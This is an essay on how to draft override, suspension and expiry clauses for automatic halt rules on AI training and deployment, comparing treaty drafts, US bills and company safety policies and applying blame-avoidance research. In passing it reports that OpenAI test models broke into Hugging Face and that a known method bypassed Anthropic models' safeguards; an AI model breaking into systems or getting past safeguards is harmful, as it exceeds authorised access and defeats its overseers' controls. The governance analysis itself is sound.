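# Designing override and suspension clauses for automatic AI halt rules

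## What an automatic halt rule is and why it needs a way to be set aside

An automatic halt rule stops the training or use of an AI system once a stated condition holds, without anyone making a new decision at that moment. Lawyers also call such rules self-executing. The condition might be a score on a safety test or an amount of computing power. No binding international rule of this kind appears to be in force for AI. Some AI companies have voluntary versions and researchers have drafted international ones, but most of the practical experience comes from budget, banking, sanctions and environmental law. Drafters must also decide whether a governing body may let the activity continue while the condition holds, and on what terms, and they set this out in the override clause.

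Governments can stop AI without an automatic rule. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, and it was clear that the department had made the decision. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the government pointed to a known way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic contested the order, and the models were fully available again on 1 July.

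An automatic rule removes that moment of decision, and one good reason to want this is that people hesitate. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which was working. He died ten days later.

### The parts of the rule

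Suppose a group of states has agreed that independent testers will examine a large model every month while a developer trains it. The testers give the model twenty tasks, each of which involves breaking into a well-defended computer system without human help. Under the agreement, the training run stops if the model succeeds at ten or more. A council of the member states oversees the arrangement.

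The *trigger* is the condition that starts the halt, here the tenth success. Drafters can choose other triggers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a set amount of computation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls triggers based on what a model can do "tripwire capabilities" and recommends that developers report worrying abilities well before the level at which work must stop. In the example, developers might report to the council at five successes.

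The *halt* is the stop itself, and the rule needs to state which activities it covers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes limits on training, post-training (further adjustment after the main run) and inference (running an existing model). The halt in the example covers only training, so a developer could keep using the copy of the model it saved the week before, which the member states may not have intended.

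An *override* is a decision by the council to let the run continue even though the trigger has occurred. A *suspension* is an override with an end date. The council sets the halt aside for, say, sixty days, after which the halt returns unless the council extends the suspension. A *carve-out* permits only a named activity, such as safety testing on the halted model, while everything else stays halted.

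An *expiry date*, or sunset, is the day on which a halt, an override or the whole rule lapses unless the members renew it in a *renewal vote*. The *default* is what happens if nobody acts or no vote succeeds. It's important but easy to overlook. If the council deadlocks, the run stays stopped under a halt that lasts until the council lifts it, but can start again under one that expires after six months unless renewed.

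### Other ways a halted run can start again

An override is one of several ways that training can resume after a halt. If the developer installs the safeguards that the rule requires, the halt ends as the rule provides, which is *ordinary lifting*. If the answers to three of the ten solved tasks turn out to have leaked into the model's training data, the trigger never really occurred, and ending the halt is a *correction*. If the members decide that ten was too low and raise the number to fifteen for every developer from now on, that is an *amendment*. In an override, the council lets this one run go ahead even though the test was sound, the safeguards are missing, and the rule has not changed.

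These differences are clear on paper but were less clear in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on its model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own safety rules, which include a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

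On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company also paused training because, in July, other OpenAI models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

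Most of the categories appear in this episode. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, which looks like ordinary lifting. OpenAI also has a correction procedure. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, teams have thirty minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An amendment was also under way, since the company was by then rewriting the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

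Whether there was also an override depends on how one reads the framework. If the stricter controls of 7 August amounted to the safeguards required at the Critical level, work that met them could continue. If they fell short, continuing was in effect an override. OpenAI specifies the required standard itself, so its reading decides the matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies a similar problem in another developer's promise to pause, which contains no explicit threshold for pausing and no account of what would count as sufficient mitigation. A strict override clause is probably wasted effort when the conditions for lifting a halt are this loose, because anyone who wants to restart will declare the conditions satisfied.

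The Astra halt was not fully automatic either, since it began with the company's judgment about uncertain results. A later OpenAI measure comes closer to being automatic. The company trains models offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### The case for an override

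Correction fixes only some test errors, because it needs an identifiable mistake, such as leaked answers or a broken grader. It is harder to deal with a test that ran exactly as written but measured the wrong thing. For example, all ten tasks that the model solved might involve the same obsolete kind of server. There is nothing to correct, yet the council might reasonably think that the danger its members had in mind is absent.

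A second test can also confirm an alarming result, as it did with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the test material had contaminated the result, so it built a new set from twenty newer flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. Doubt about a test is therefore a reason to run another one before considering an override.

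Unforeseen emergencies make a stronger case for an override. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Finke uses this scenario to justify giving individual members a right to withdraw at four months' notice. An override would let the members respond together and stay in the agreement.

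Then there are halts that do more harm than good. OpenAI conceded that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on fixing their own weaknesses, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If attacks increase while the model best able to find the holes sits idle, the cost of the halt goes up every week. Perez adds an example from chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the very release that it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to stop the process in a set order. I doubt

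 that this carries over to training runs, which developers can usually save and resume. It fits deployed systems better, where a hospital or a grid operator may depend on the model that has just gone dark.

An override may also keep members from leaving. Finke argues that violations are more likely when an agreement preserves too little of its members' sovereignty. A government that badly wants a run to continue, and has no lawful way to ask, may leave the agreement or openly ignore it.

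### The case against

The main objection is that an override returns the decision to the people the rule was supposed to bind. OpenAI's arrangement is a small-scale example. An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards suffice, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. That leadership also has a business to run, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. Outsiders might therefore want someone else to make the decision, although none of this shows that anyone decided badly about Astra.

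*On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, draws a comparison with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. A council of governments would also face pressure, from national developers and from fear of rivals.

A mistaken halt wastes time and money, but the council can end it next month, while a mistaken override may leave behind a model that nobody can effectively recall. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that avoiding the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing one afterwards, because containment means monitoring how people run the model, even on small clusters of chips.

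Let D be the harm caused by the halt, L the loss if the run continues and the model is as dangerous as the test indicates, and p the probability that it is. If the halt would prevent the loss, overriding it makes sense only when p × L is smaller than D, that is, when p is below D/L. If L is a thousand times D, the council would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the alarm is false. A real emergency raises D, which makes an override easier to justify. Lobbying has the same effect when it persuades the council that D is larger than it is.

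This is a good argument for making overrides difficult, but a weaker one for having no override clause, because a halt can still end without one. The members can amend the rule, pressure the testers to find an error, or withdraw. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties can also end a treaty at any time if they all consent. A treaty with no override clause therefore already has a crude override, but it requires unanimity and ends the whole agreement to let a single training run proceed.

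### The trouble with blame

Preventing hesitation is a respectable reason for an automatic rule. Officials may also want one because stopping a valuable AI project makes enemies, and a rule lets them say they had no choice. Political scientists call this *blame avoidance*, which means choosing rules or actions so that others carry the responsibility for bad outcomes.

An override clause means that officials can no longer blame the rule alone for a halt. Suppose the model in the example has just solved its tenth task. Without a clause, a minister can tell the developer that the test stopped the run and that the government can't change that. With one, the developer will call the next morning to ask for a vote, and the council will be responsible for each further day of the halt, because it could have ended it. If the council overrides the halt and the model does damage, the members who voted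 in favour will have to explain their votes, as will those who voted against if the council declines and a rival state pulls ahead.

Public opinion gives little protection to an official deciding whether to restart a halted run. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. Restarting the run would go against the wishes of many voters, but an official who refused would still have to answer to the developer and its customers.

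Officials who see this coming have reasons to draft the clause badly. They can make the vote so hard to win that nobody could expect them to win it, which protects them but makes the override unusable in an emergency. Or they can make overrides so quiet and routine that nobody notices them, and the halt then hardly restricts anything. The central difficulty in designing these clauses is making the power usable in a real emergency, by people who would often rather not have it, without letting it become the normal way past the rule.

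Drafters have four main kinds of clause to work with, and can combine them:

- A *supermajority override* lets the council set a halt aside only with a share of the votes well above half, such as two thirds.
- A *time-limited suspension* sets the halt aside until a fixed date, after which the halt returns unless the council extends the suspension.
- An *expiry date with a renewal vote* makes the halt, the override or the whole rule lapse unless the members vote to keep it.
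- A *reason-giving duty* obliges those who override to state their grounds and justify them.

Two tests apply to each. The first is who gets blamed when things go badly, including for doing nothing. The second is whether its use becomes routine. The obvious measure of that is the *override rate*, the share of triggered halts that the council sets aside. If the council overrides nineteen halts in twenty, the rule is little more than a delay, though the fault may be a trigger that goes off too easily. A low rate needs checking too, because a council can keep its rate at zero by finding a testing error, instead of overriding the halt, whenever a large developer trips the rule.

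## What current AI proposals say about lifting a halt

Drafters will find very little to copy in existing law. Perez reviewed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company safety policies, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's law on AI. Some let an authority order a halt, some require a company to carry one out, and some require a built-in way to stop the system. None fully specifies when operation may resume. Perez acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete, but a few missed laws wouldn't change this conclusion much.

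Most of the seven also cut off a service or its use rather than a training run. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system while it operates. Under the EU act, the company using the system and the human overseer can do this, but no public authority can do it for them. The promises to hold back development come from three developers' safety frameworks and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, none of which has legal force.

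Unenacted proposals go further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty in two versions. One accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and sets out its rules on training in Article IV. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the other in November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, which would pause a model's development only if safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

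US Senator Bernie Sanders has drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a plan by Sanders and Representative Casar to pause advanced AI development as a whole. Among companies, Anthropic has the most detailed rules on delay, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic has since added a short waiting period, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

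The table compares how each halt begins and ends. FLOP is a count of the arithmetic operations that chips perform during training.

| Text | Trigger | Who may lift the halt | Vote | Time limit | Reasons | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's book version, If Anyone Builds It | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or worrying signs in a smaller one | The treaty's agency | Two thirds of the Executive Council for carve-outs; none to resume a paused run | None | None in the training article | The run stays stopped |
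| MIRI's later version, Scher and colleagues | The same | The treaty's technical body | None, but the US or China can veto | None for carve-outs; 30 days for emergency changes of threshold | None in the training article | The run stays stopped; the emergency change lapses |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
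| Sanders and Casar | The bill becomes law | A new federal agency, by setting rules | None | None | None in the summary | The pause continues |
| U.S. Senate data centre bill | The bill becomes law | Congress, by passing further laws | Ordinary legislation | None | None, but a list of conditions | Construction stays halted |
| Anthropic policy, when the company is well ahead | A "highly capable" model without a strong safety argument | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Their approval | Ends if the lead ends | Published risk reports | The delay continues while the lead lasts |
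| Anthropic's waiting period, Lotz | The company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" | Nobody needs to | None | 14 days | None mentioned | The wait ends |

### The treaties

Both MIRI treaty drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models. Developers must report smaller runs above 10²², which can then go ahead under supervision. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but chose computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They deliberately set the limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would permit. The limit would bind every leading developer from the first day, and they would keep requesting exceptions. Both drafts list safety evaluations,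 self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates for exceptions.

The two versions differ on what happens if a developer reports a planned new run of, say, 5 × 10²² FLOP and the agency doesn't reply. In the book version, the run counts as approved after thirty days. The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs longer, and a government that finds the delay excessive can appeal to the agency's director or to the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. In the November 2025 version, American and Chinese inspectors have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so the chips stay idle until both have signed. In both versions, a run that the agency has already paused stays paused if the agency doesn't respond.

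The agency's power to pause runs is the part of the treaty most like the council in the earlier example. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can stop a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Neither version attaches a test score or a deadline to this power.

In the book version, the agency decides whether to resume. In the November 2025 version, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, and at first the only members are the United States and China. Read literally, the veto covers pause orders, so the United States could cancel a pause on an American run the same day, without China's agreement, an end date or an explanation. This one-vote override may be unintended, since the drafters' commentary presents the veto as a check on a body that can act quickly. China's inspectors could respond by refusing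 to approve the next American run, and that threat would probably keep such vetoes rare. But anyone who borrows this structure should exempt pause orders from the veto, or require both members' votes to cancel one.

The book version has a different gap, because raising the training limit for everyone appears to take fewer votes than getting a carve-out for a single run. A carve-out takes two thirds of the Executive Council, but *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It lets the treaty's technical secretariat change definitions and methods of implementation with the approval of a simple majority, and the training limits appear to fall under this. On a council of fifteen, a government with eight votes on its side could then raise the limit but couldn't get a carve-out, which takes ten. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by having the technical body grant carve-outs and letting either Council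 member veto a carve-out or a new limit, so nobody gains by asking for the broader change.

Under the proposal, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the training limits immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless both governments on the Council approve it. If the Director-General cut the main limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ on 2 March, it would return to 10²⁴ on 1 April unless both had approved the cut. Either government could therefore restore the looser limit by withholding approval.

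The wording also allows emergency changes that loosen the rule. A Director-General could argue that the existing limit endangers security, perhaps because a country outside the treaty is advancing quickly, and raise it tenfold for thirty days. Nvidia's H100 chip, which the treaty uses as its yardstick, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in thirty days, so roughly 7,800 of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations before the old limit returned, and the finished model would remain afterwards. The inspectors are the main protection against this, because both countries' representatives would still have to approve the run before it began.

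Changing the treaty itself is harder. In the book version, a third of the member states must agree to consider an amendment, and one negative vote then defeats it, but an amendment recommended by the Council passes unless a member rejects it within ninety days. For the later version, MIRI's *Summary* lists amendment by consensus of the Council, a review conference every three years and a right to withdraw with twelve months' notice. The *Summary* mentions no end date for the ban, whereas Finke has a plan for ending an agreement.

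Scholefield and colleagues specify much less. Under their treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and audit every model above it. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the member states must ensure that development pauses. The developer has to convince the institutes that the model is safe enough. But the recommendations contain no procedure for ending a pause or for resolving disagreements between institutes, such as when the British institute considers a model too dangerous and the American one doesn't.

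Disagreements over whether to lift a halt are likely to be awkward. In their review of other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. That institute would then have the best evidence, but it would also answer to the government with the most to gain from a restart.

The same review cites a researcher, Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Some pauses will therefore turn out to be mistakes, which is a good reason for the treaty to include a procedure for lifting them. Without one, the institutes will have to invent a procedure while a developer presses them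 for an answer.

### The American bills

Under both Sanders proposals, the halt starts when the bill becomes law and ends when the government has completed a task. The halt doesn't depend on tests or computation.

Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September 2026, before releasing the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their proposed pause would end once a new federal agency is running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The accompanying ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

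This arrangement gives control over the pause to whoever controls the agency. A president who wanted the pause to end could appoint a head quickly and press for minimal rules, and one who wanted it to last could leave the post empty. Neither would have to claim that AI had become safer or more dangerous. Sanders and Casar also propose up to twenty years in prison for individuals who violate the pause and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A developer facing these penalties needs to know the exact day on which the rules became clear enough. A published declaration by the agency would settle the date and identify who had decided to let development restart.

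The U.S. Senate data centre bill is more explicit about what would end its moratorium. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. Existing centres could keep running, but owners couldn't upgrade them or build new ones until Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. Among other things, the government would have to review AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the gains. New centres couldn't raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and nearby communities could reject them. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

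The requirement for express words is worth copying. Without it, a company could argue in court that some later AI law had met the conditions and ended the moratorium by implication. The conditions are weaker than they look, because one Congress can't bind the next, and a later one could repeal the moratorium in one sentence of ordinary legislation without meeting any of them. These conditions would still exert political pressure, since anyone voting for a bare repeal would have to explain why they were dropping the promise about electricity bills. It would also be easy to tell who was responsible for the restart, which it would not be under the agency's rules in the Sanders and Casar plan.

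### Company policies

A company can rewrite its own halt rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic had earlier committed to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and the October 2024 update of its policy still referred to a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for, so in effect it amended the rule in advance to avoid having to override it later.

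Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

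Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. That is probably the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The promise for a company well ahead also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would then no longer be obliged to hold the model back, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before.

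Anthropic can still pause when neither promise requires it, and it has. Lotz reports that in November 2026 Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. This is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without a rule, even to its own disadvantage, but not that it would stop when a rival had just released something better.

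Anthropic's policy requires more justification than any of the treaties or bills. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous too, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs in the report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. When the argument about competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve it.

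A treaty council could borrow this idea by requiring more signatures for an override justified by a rival's actions than for one justified by a flawed test, because claims about a rival are easy to make and hard to check. Anthropic's version is limited because the company writes the report and can redact the public copy, although it must disclose that each redaction exists. An outside reviewer has to examine the full report only if it covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant, or if the trust asks for a review.

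OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly and remains more protective than the rival. If several companies have such clauses, one company's relaxed safeguards can entitle a second to relax its own, which can then give the first grounds to relax further. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.

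Waiting periods are another way to slow development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a small first step towards such a limit, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". The wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so staff could presumably use the new model for safety testing in the meantime.

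A fixed fourteen-day wait ends automatically, so nobody has to vote for the restart or take the blame for it. A short wait also gives people less reason to seek an override than an open-ended halt does. But the wait ends whether or not the testers have finished. If they find something alarming on day thirteen, another rule has to keep the model out of use, and that rule will need its own conditions for lifting.

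### Halts that an official orders

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, resembles an automatic rule in that it has triggers. One is unintended conduct by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend.

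These events would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown, but wouldn't trigger one automatically. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A company that defied a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

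One official would therefore be held responsible for acting too early or too late, and could hesitate as the passengers at the escalator did. The option to slow a system instead of shutting it down might at least make a restart easier to manage, because a Secretary who was nervous about lifting a shutdown all at once could let the model run at reduced capacity first.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a halt of this kind. Perez recounts that it covered two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable went to the public on 9 June, three days before the order, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

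The models returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards, the government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable was back worldwide nineteen days after the order. Perez calls this a structured reopening, with each stage depending on evidence, and points out that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening. It is a useful precedent for drafters because trusted users could regain access first, while others waited for the repair.

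The halt appeared to be lifted in the ordinary way, after the company repaired a safeguard that had failed. However, the government never published its order, stated the legal basis for it, or disclosed a specific security finding. Anthropic had argued that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

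Outsiders can't tell how much the new filter influenced the decision and how much Anthropic's objections did. The next developer in this position should concentrate on repairing its safeguards if the filter was decisive, but on collecting evidence about its competitors if the comparison with other models was.

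## Work out who will be blamed, and for what

The officials who let Anthropic's models return in the summer of 2026 took little personal risk. The government had published neither its order nor its reasons, so if the new filter had failed a week later, voters would have struggled to name anyone responsible. A council that overrides a halt under a written clause is easier to blame, and its members will consider that before they vote. Drafters can predict much of the council's behaviour by working out who would be blamed in each case.

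Much of the theory comes from the political scientist Kent Weaver, who argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains (a *negativity bias*), so a politician who pleases one group and hurts another of the same size loses more support than they gain. Politicians respond by keeping awkward choices off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing decisions to someone else, or backing whichever side is popular.

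An automatic rule keeps a choice off the agenda. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, studied indexing, which adjusts benefits, wages or tax brackets for inflation without a new vote. By then, programmes with indexing made up more than a third of the US federal budget. This was puzzling, because indexing takes away legislators' chance to claim credit for voting for bigger pensions in an election year. Weaver looked at six areas, including social security, food stamps and the minimum wage, and concluded that legislators had often given up the credit because they worried more about blame. The six also included Congress's own pay, where members have reason to prefer a formula because it spares them from voting for their own raise.

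Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, examined statistics that automatically trigger policy changes. Governments adopt these triggers to save work, reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame, and the same motives affect which statistic they choose. Weaver found that triggers often make policy harmfully rigid and cause political fights over the statistics themselves.

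An AI halt would probably start the same fight. In the earlier example, training stops when the model solves a tenth hacking task, so the developer would dispute that result, asking whether the model had help or the grader was too generous. The testers would have to answer these objections, and they are probably less used to political pressure than ministers are. A usable override clause gives the testers some protection, because a developer that accepts the result but wants to continue anyway can take its case to the council.

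### Three ways to avoid blame

Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, sorted blame avoidance into three kinds, as summarised in Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game*. *Agency strategies* move formal responsibility to another person or organisation. *Presentational strategies* change how the public sees an event, through spin or by keeping a low profile. *Policy strategies* change what officials do, for example by having them follow a strict protocol so that nobody makes a judgment that others could criticise.

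A council with an override power could use all three strategies. It could appoint a technical panel and always follow its advice, which is an agency strategy. It could call the override a "recalibration" and announce it on a Friday evening. Or it could choose a policy that leaves nobody to blame, such as a halt that expires after sixty days unless the members vote to keep it. If they don't vote, training resumes and no member has approved it.

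An international council also gives national politicians a new scapegoat. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes the economist Roland Vaubel, who made this argument about the International Monetary Fund in 1986. Governments that borrow from the Fund can blame it for unpopular conditions, and lending governments avoid the resentment they would face if they imposed the conditions themselves. A minister whose country voted against an override could likewise tell a developer at home that the council had refused it. Publishing each member's vote would prevent this.

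Expert panels protect politicians from blame less reliably than they appear to. *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (Hood, 2002) describes a dilemma that became obvious during Britain's BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. If politicians choose experts from one school of thought, the experts will probably agree, and they are easier to blame if they are wrong. But other experts are then more likely to dispute the advice, and the politicians end up sharing the blame. A council that picked only testers who thought current AI models were harmless would have this problem the first time it overrode a halt.

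None of this proves that a particular clause is a bad idea. Boerbaitz reports Hood's argument that an arrangement can deflect blame and also work better than what it replaced, and adds that outsiders can rarely tell which of these its designers wanted. Drafters can leave the motive open and ask what the arrangement would lead people to do.

### The four possible outcomes

After the trigger occurs, the council either keeps the halt or sets it aside, and the danger is either real or not. The table shows what happens in each case.

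| Outcome | Who suffers | How visible the harm is | Whether people can trace it to a named decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt kept, danger real | The developer and its customers; everyone else escapes the danger | The cost of the halt is visible, but the disaster it prevented isn't | To the rule, and to the council if it refused an override |
| Halt kept, danger not real | The developer, its customers and anyone the model would have helped | The cost is visible, but few people can tell that it was unnecessary | To the rule, and to the council if it refused an override |
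| Halt set aside, danger real | Anyone the model harms, including people in countries with no vote | Possibly very high, but perhaps not for months or years | To the override vote, if investigators can connect the harm to the model |
| Halt set aside, danger not real | Hardly anyone, though rivals that obeyed their own halts lose ground | Low | To the override vote, but nobody has much reason to look |

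When the council keeps a halt in place, outsiders can hardly tell whether it prevented a disaster or delayed a harmless model, because in both cases the developer loses money and no disaster follows. Officials who prevent a disaster therefore get little credit and may face the same complaints as if the model had been harmless. Later evidence can sometimes suggest that a halt was unnecessary, such as when a rival releases a similar model and no harm follows. That would embarrass the council, while evidence that a halt was necessary would be much harder to find.

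Setting a halt aside is more informative, because people can then see what the model does. But any harm may come late. Suppose the council overrides a halt in March, the developer releases the model in September, and criminals use it to shut down a port the following February. Some of the members who voted may have left office by then. Those who remain can blame the developer for releasing the model and failing to spot the criminals' accounts, and the port for neglecting its security.

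A ban can also bring blame quickly. Hood gives the example of Britain's ban on selling beef on the bone, a precaution against BSE. The new Labour government was anxious to avoid the criticism that ministers in the previous Conservative government had suffered for rash assurances that beef was safe. But few shoppers could see the danger, and public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it began. The government was blamed for the missing beef, and people willing to break the law made the ban awkward to enforce.

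### Whether people blame whoever made the decision

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating a decision. In the main version of their experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could split twenty points equally, giving each player five, or unfairly, giving A and B nine each and the other two players, the receivers, one each. A could also make B choose instead. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

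The experimenters then let one receiver, picked at random, punish the others by giving up one point to take away up to seven in total. After an unfair split, receivers had only one point left, so punishing someone meant giving up everything they had earned in the game, but most were still willing to do it.

When A made the unfair choice personally, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B made the same choice, receivers took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating reduced A's punishment by about 69%, although A had as much to gain from the unfair split as B did. The A players seem to have expected this, since 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when receivers could.

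In another version, A could be fair or delegate but couldn't choose the unfair split directly. Delegating was the only way for A to get the extra points, so the motive should have been fairly obvious. Receivers still took only 1.53 points from A after an unfair result. This is similar to a government that promises never to override a halt but hands the decision to a panel it expects to override the halt. When groups played ten rounds, receivers kept sparing A even with practice, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

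In another version, which is closer to an automatic rule, A could delegate to a computerised die that everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose unfairly in person. The die removed about 36% of the punishment, roughly half as much as a human delegate did. If this applies to halts, an agency that makes the decision will protect politicians more than an automatic rule will, because the rule leaves nobody else to punish.

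A halt rule differs from a die in that people write it for a reason and choose its threshold, possibly years before it stops anyone's work. That delay might protect them from blame, but a badly chosen threshold could make them look more responsible than someone who rolled a die. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, and its participants weren't judging an algorithm or a safety test.

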